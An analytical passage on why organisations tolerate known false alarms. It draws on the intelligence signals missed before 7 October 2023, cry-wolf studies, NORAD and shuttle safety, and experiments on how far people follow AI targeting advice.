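During the first discussion that evening, officials noted that SIM cards came on in Gaza every few weeks. No infiltration had followed any of the earlier occasions, including one at Passover 2022. Intelligence officers reassured commanders that this had happened many times before, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Timeline probes October 6, hours leading up to October 7 massacre*.

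Accounts differ on how similar the earlier activations were. According to the Shin Bet's published findings, summarised in Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), 45 cards came on gradually from the evening of 5 October, and a similar number had done so at the same time the year before. But Ilnai (2024) reports in *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'* that far more cards came on than before, across a wider area. According to The Jerusalem Post, the army and the Shin Bet denied a report of 1,000 cards and said there were dozens. The Shin Bet had the data, so its count is probably right, but it also had an interest in showing that the comparison with the previous year had been reasonable.

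The earlier activations may not all have been drills. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that, according to wartime investigations, Hamas had come close to carrying out its invasion plan at least twice, around the Passover and Independence Day holidays of 2022 and 2023. Nobody has publicly tied the SIM card activations of Passover 2022 to an attack that Hamas called off, but the timing fits. If they were connected, Israeli officers treated a narrowly avoided attack as evidence that the signal was harmless.

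The officers also had a formal warning model, a list of signs that together should indicate a Nukhba raid. The main sign was that the fighters' ordinary phones would disappear from the network when they entered tunnels near the border. The phones were still connected that night. Ilnai writes that most of the fighters did not yet know about the attack, and that they later crossed above ground. A report carried by Israel National News claims that the model would have produced an alert if anyone had activated it. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though they agree that the model's designers had not planned for a large invasion.

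### Why commanders did not raise the alert

The clearest example of a previous false alarm comes from the Gaza Division. Earlier in 2023 its intelligence staff expected an imminent attack, and the commander, Avi Rosenfeld, put the whole sector on high alert. Special forces set ambushes while attack helicopters and drones flew overhead, but no attack came. On 7 October Rosenfeld did not raise the alert, and he recommended leaving battalion commanders at home. The earlier false alarm may have influenced him, but another explanation, offered by Ilnai, is that he relied on the Shin Bet and military intelligence, neither of which predicted a raid that night.

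The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, did not dismiss the signs. His staff had earlier let him sleep through a vague warning about a threat to a former defence minister, and a bomb had then exploded on the former minister's cycling route. Halevi was angry, so on 7 October they woke him. According to Ilnai, he wrote "Do not think this is nothing" at the top of a page and listed ways Hamas might attack. He asked for troops at a beach and at a tunnel, but his officers decided that a squad already assigned to the beach was enough, and nobody sent a ground force to the tunnel.

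Halevi and his officers also wanted to protect the source. The SIM operation had taken years, and visible movements might have told Hamas that Israel was tracking the cards. Responding to a false alarm could therefore deprive Israel of its next warning. At 3:30 a.m. a senior officer told the air force to avoid conspicuous actions. One former officer who knew Halevi doubts that protecting the source was the main motive and thinks Halevi wanted to control every decision himself.

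The army's inquiry concluded that commanders could have improved readiness without exposing the source. That seems right for at least some measures. For example, soldiers could have put on their equipment inside their bases without anyone in Gaza noticing.

The army also held a fixed belief about Hamas, much as it had about Egypt in 1973. In its summary, quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), the army admits that it wrongly assumed Hamas was not preparing for a large war. Ilnai reports that none of the three generals on Halevi's call that night knew of the invasion plan Israel had obtained. In the early hours, the Shin Bet warned of a possible small infiltration and sent a special team of about a dozen people to the border. The history of harmless activations helps explain why most officers expected no attack.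 Those who suspected one prepared for a few dozen fighters because of the belief about Hamas.

The evidence on this is weaker than one might expect from the number of official findings. An expert panel under retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and rated the one on the night before the attack among the five worst, Ynetnews reports. The panel itself found that the army had collected enough intelligence to justify an alert, and that nobody made a comprehensive assessment that night, according to Israel National News.

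### Experiments on the cry-wolf effect

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested the effect in the laboratory and described the results in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would soon receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. Measurements such as heart rate showed less fear the second time. This is good evidence that a single false alarm can reduce fear of the next alarm, but an officer who feels less afraid may still follow the procedure.

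In an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), students worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real. Most of the others responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are real. With 100 alarms, 25 of them real, a person who answers 25 at random will miss about 19 real ones and respond to about 19 false ones. Ignoring every alarm would produce only 25 errors, all of them misses, while answering every alarm would produce 75 false responses and no misses. Answering them all is best if a miss is more than three times as harmful as a false response, and answering none is best otherwise.

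Wickens and colleagues (2009) found little sign of a "cry wolf" effect among professional air traffic controllers. They examined 495 alerts, recorded during live operations, that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or reacted more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

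The controllers could see the aircraft tracks for themselves, so they did not have to judge an alert only by how often earlier ones had been false. Responding usually took only a radio call. More than half the alerts were real, so the study can't show how controllers would behave if nearly every alert were false, as with most military warnings.

Outside the laboratory, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Residents usually can't check a tornado warning against radar, and sheltering interrupts what they are doing. The effect therefore seems strongest when people have no independent view of the threat, when responding is disruptive, and when few alarms are real. All three conditions applied to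 the Israeli commanders in 2023.

The commanders also faced an opponent who could create false alarms on purpose. A source told Ilnai that Hamas drove one truck along the border fence, then ten, and eventually about 30 every morning, until "everyone became accustomed to it." Protests also took place at the fence in the months before the attack. Each time they ended, the Israeli army lowered its alert level, and Hamas could watch how it did so.

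## Why organisations accept errors they know about

Israeli commanders had to worry that a visible response to a false alarm would expose their source. By contrast, an organisation that can check its alarms with little effort or risk should accept a great many false alarms if a miss could be catastrophic.

In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith apply this reasoning to the fable's shepherd. With the costs they assume, he should have called for help whenever he thought there was at least a 10% chance of a wolf, even though up to 90% of his alarms might then have been false. The villagers stopped responding when about 67% had been false, apparently without ever having compared the cost of responding with the cost of losing the flock.

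This defence of false alarms depends on four conditions:

- The organisation has measured how often its alarms are false.
- Someone has time to check an alarm before acting on it.
- The first response is reversible.
- The costs include those of everyone whom a false alarm affects.

NORAD's routine missile conferences of 1979 and 1980 came close to meeting all of these conditions. Officers counted the conferences, had several minutes to compare sensor readings, and usually took no action more drastic than conferring by telephone.

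How a military responds to a warning matters as much as the sensor that produces it. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, modelled four rules for launching American nuclear weapons, from launch on warning to launch on impact. For each rule, they calculated the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that the United States would be unable to respond to a real attack. The same satellites, with the same false-alarm rate, are much more dangerous under launch on warning than under launch on impact. A country that waits for the first explosions can survive any number of false warnings, but it may lose the forces it meant to respond with.

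Crews who remember past false alarms can become less willing to act on warnings, which also limits how many false alarms it makes sense to accept. The simple cost rule leaves out this cry-wolf effect, but the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell included it in the choice of threshold in *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (1986). Suppose a sensitive setting detects 99% of attacks, but the crew, tired of false alarms, acts on only 60% of warnings. The force then responds to 59% of attacks. With a stricter setting that detects 85% of attacks and a crew that acts on 95% of warnings, it would respond to 81%.

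Disasters are a poor sample for judging whether an organisation chose well. Paté-Cornell, in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, notes that when people act on a warning in time, there is often nothing to see afterwards, especially in intelligence work. Chan (1979), in *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, urges similar caution about after-the-fact explanations of warning failures. He also argues that a forecast should not be judged on accuracy alone, because its value depends on the policy it serves.

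Some failures may be unavoidable even in a well-run organisation. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* used formerly classified archives to document close calls with American nuclear weapons. He concluded that the problems "were not the product of incompetent organizations" (quoted in Milan, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

Sagan's work belongs to a school that began with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought accidents were inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and whose failures spread quickly. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups. If they are right, an organisation can't excuse a known error just by pointing out that its system is complicated.

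### Blame and costs to outsiders

Missing an attack can end an officer's career, as it did for the captain of USS Stark, while waking a colonel over a false alarm loses the officer some goodwill. Officers will therefore raise more alarms than the country would want.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites several psychological studies in which people blamed harmful action more than equally harmful inaction. By that standard, shooting down an airliner would usually attract more blame than letting through a missile that did as much harm. But a watch officer has a duty to act, so an inquiry into a missed attack will probably be less forgiving than the people in those studies. The pressure to accept false positives is therefore likely to be stronger for warnings and other mild responses than for lethal ones.

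Punishing people for false alarms would not necessarily solve the problem. According to i2Insights' *Accountability and adapting to surprises*, people who consider an accountability system illegitimate become defensive, obscure information and stop using reporting systems.

An organisation that counts only its own losses will also set its threshold too low. Suppose a force would lose 99 units from a miss and one from a false alarm, so it acts when the probability of a threat reaches 1%. If somebody else also loses 99 units from each false alarm, a threshold that counts everyone's losses is about 50%. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is right, the families of wrongly marked men suffered losses of this kind. Paté-Cornell argues that balancing the two errors requires a value judgment, and leaving outsiders out of the calculation is one such judgment.

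An organisation may also learn of outsiders' losses slowly and in pieces. Paté-Cornell gives the example of the Ford Explorer, a car whose Firestone tyres blew out unusually often. Ford's warranty covered the car and Firestone's covered the tyres, which split the evidence between the two companies. An insurer detected the first signals in 1998, but Ford reacted only after 500 injuries and about 150 deaths. A military force that bombs the wrong house abroad may never hear from the survivors.

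### Output targets and repair budgets

False positives count as output because a wrong name makes a target list longer just as a correct one does. The 5,000 targets a day that Maven can reportedly process include any mistakes.

Dulac and colleagues describe a similar pressure at NASA. More shuttle flights helped the agency justify its budget but left less time for maintenance and testing. Before the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down to a space-station launch, while managers said safety came first. Blair (2014) endorses Eric Schlosser's similar finding that the perceived need to have nuclear weapons ready for use overrode concern for their safety.

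Repairs compete for money with new equipment, and a successful repair produces nothing visible. NORAD's officers said they had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm and learned there was no money for one. Marcus and Nichols's *On the Edge*, a study of two nuclear power plants over several years, concluded that organisations can drift toward disaster unless they distribute resources so that they can learn from unusual events.

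Leaving some faults unrepaired is still reasonable. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, though some had backups. It also had more than 3,000 waivers that let it fly with unresolved problems. The shuttle would never have flown if every problem had to be resolved first, but with so many waivers, somebody has to know which ones matter most.

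In 1990, Paté-Cornell and a student mapped the risk of failure among the tiles that protected the space shuttle from heat. They found that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk. NASA used the map to decide which tiles to inspect first, and raised technicians' pay to keep experienced staff. But managers at the centre that set maintenance procedures decided the study did not justify changing them, and nobody developed an effective way to test the glue without damaging the tiles.

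### Errors that nobody records

Sailors on USS Gettysburg did not properly report faults in the ship's identification equipment, so the people on watch did not know about them. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) lists such structural barriers, along with blind spots and denial of risk, among the reasons organisations fail to act on warning signals. Secrecy makes such failures harder to correct. Blair argues that it allowed dangers in the American nuclear arsenal to go unnoticed and uncorrected.

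An organisation can also keep careful records of the wrong thing. Paté-Cornell put the risk of losing a shuttle because of its tiles at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, partly because technicians had found some tiles poorly glued. NASA thought this estimate was too high. A contractor redid the analysis using the number of tiles that had come off in flight, which was only one in 68 flights, and the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, it returned to about 1 in 1,000.

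Counting poorly glued tiles was the better measure because technicians could find them before they came off. The equivalent for an air-defence crew is to count the times friendly aircraft fail to answer an IFF query, since these failures are far more common than shootdowns.

NASA eventually lost her report and asked for a copy the day after Columbia broke up. (The debris that struck Columbia seems to have hit the edge of the wing first, a part that her study had mostly left out.)

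### Human checks without time or information

Organisations often tolerate a machine's errors because they expect a person to catch them. That person needs time to check and information that the machine did not use. One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each person the Lavender program had marked. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They also think that the program's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, whoever set the threshold bears more of the responsibility.

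Making a system more accurate can lead people to check its output less carefully. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has just seen 999 correct answers has little reason to check the next one closely.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

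In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI program or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and participants could change their answers after reading it.

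People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. This rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. These figures come from a fitted curve, and few participants were near its upper end. They also include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a lower figure isn't necessarily better.

Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

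Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
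|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice when they received it (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the better measure, because about half the rounds in the row above it contained no wrong advice to follow. The uncertainty ranges for the two estimates, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap.

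The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. Guessing would have given 50% correct answers in the practice rounds, so many members of the public were probably guessing and had little reason to stick to their first answer. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice mainly because they could see it was wrong, in which case their training in AI may have contributed little. The groups also took the test three years apart, and the public came from nine countries.

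Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and interpret this as aversion to algorithms. But only about half the rounds contained correct advice, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly 90% of it to reach that figure. The researchers seem to have counted everyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, including people who had agreed with the AI from the start.

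The published rates in both studies combine false positives, where an AI calls a friendly aircraft an enemy, with misses, where it calls an enemy friendly. People may be more willing to follow one kind of mistake than the other.

Survey experiments are good at isolating the effect of a single change, such as describing an adviser as well tested, because participants are randomly assigned a description. They can't provide an error rate for a crew in combat. The participants worked alone and risked nothing. They also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas a Patriot crew sees the computer's classification from the start, so the experiments may understate automation bias. The experiments didn't test what happens when an army instructs operators to trust a machine, a danger that Kahn and colleagues acknowledge.

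Peacetime evidence from real units has a similar limit. Dulac and colleagues note that the researchers who praised the reliability of aircraft carriers studied them when crews could delay flights in bad weather without serious consequences.

### Matching remedies to causes

Recording every false alarm reveals errors that nobody had counted and gives people evidence when they ask for a repair. It works best if people can report mistakes without fear of punishment. Paté-Cornell praises an Australian system in which anaesthetists anonymously report problems after operations, although according to her table they reported only 10% to 20% of events. The reports were still enough to estimate that a breathing circuit came apart in about seven of every 10,000 operations.

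People may still disagree about what the records mean. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* examines how four actors learned from the 1994 sinking of the ferry Estonia, and criticises earlier models of such learning for leaving out conflict and politics.

A second reviewer strengthens a weak human check, as long as they do not rely on the first. If one reviewer catches 80% of false positives, two who work independently would catch 96%. But if each is less careful because the other is there, and so catches only half, together they would catch 75%, which is less than one careful reviewer would catch alone.

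Sagan identified this shirking as one of three ways extra guards could make a nuclear site less secure. The other two were errors that affect every guard at once and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel better protected. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) ran a simulation that supported two of the three ideas. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) argues that these issues arise in virtually any system where someone must decide how many people to assign to a task critical to safety or security.

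The American Scholar's *On the Brink* adds that each extra precaution makes a system more complicated and can give its operators false confidence. Its example is from 2007, when personnel mistakenly placed six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under an aircraft's wing. Dulac and colleagues therefore prefer to remove a hazard where possible, a remedy that does not depend on anyone's attention. NORAD did this when it took the number of missiles out of its test messages.

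A reversible first response reduces the harm that a false alarm does to outsiders, and gives an officer less reason to fear raising the alarm. But a response that a force can easily reverse may still hurt other people. Paté-Cornell warns that a false report of a terrorist attack could lead to a mass evacuation, which carries serious risks. And when a missile is seconds away, a crew may have no mild response that would protect it.

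Showing a finding's uncertainty and origin gives the reviewer some of the missing information. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the description said that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained. The matched members of the public responded almost equally to both descriptions. But the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so advice with that label was no more reliable. An undeserved label, such as the standard format of the false report about the Chinese ship, could therefore mislead people who pay attention to labels.

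Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs make people think critically and verify the answer themselves.

None of these measures changes what commanders gain from producing more targets or keeping a system in service. Changing that requires giving the authority to withdraw a faulty system to someone whose career does not depend on its output. Dulac and colleagues doubt that safety will consistently take priority over such incentives unless safeguards require it. The force should also agree beforehand on what would trigger a withdrawal, and choose an early warning sign, such as a rise in failed identification friend-or-foe (IFF) checks.

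Withdrawing a detection system carries its own risk, because the threat may still be there. The US Air Force accepted that risk when it restricted Patriot in 2003. The decision to withdraw is much easier if the force has a replacement ready, as NORAD did with its backup computer in 1980.
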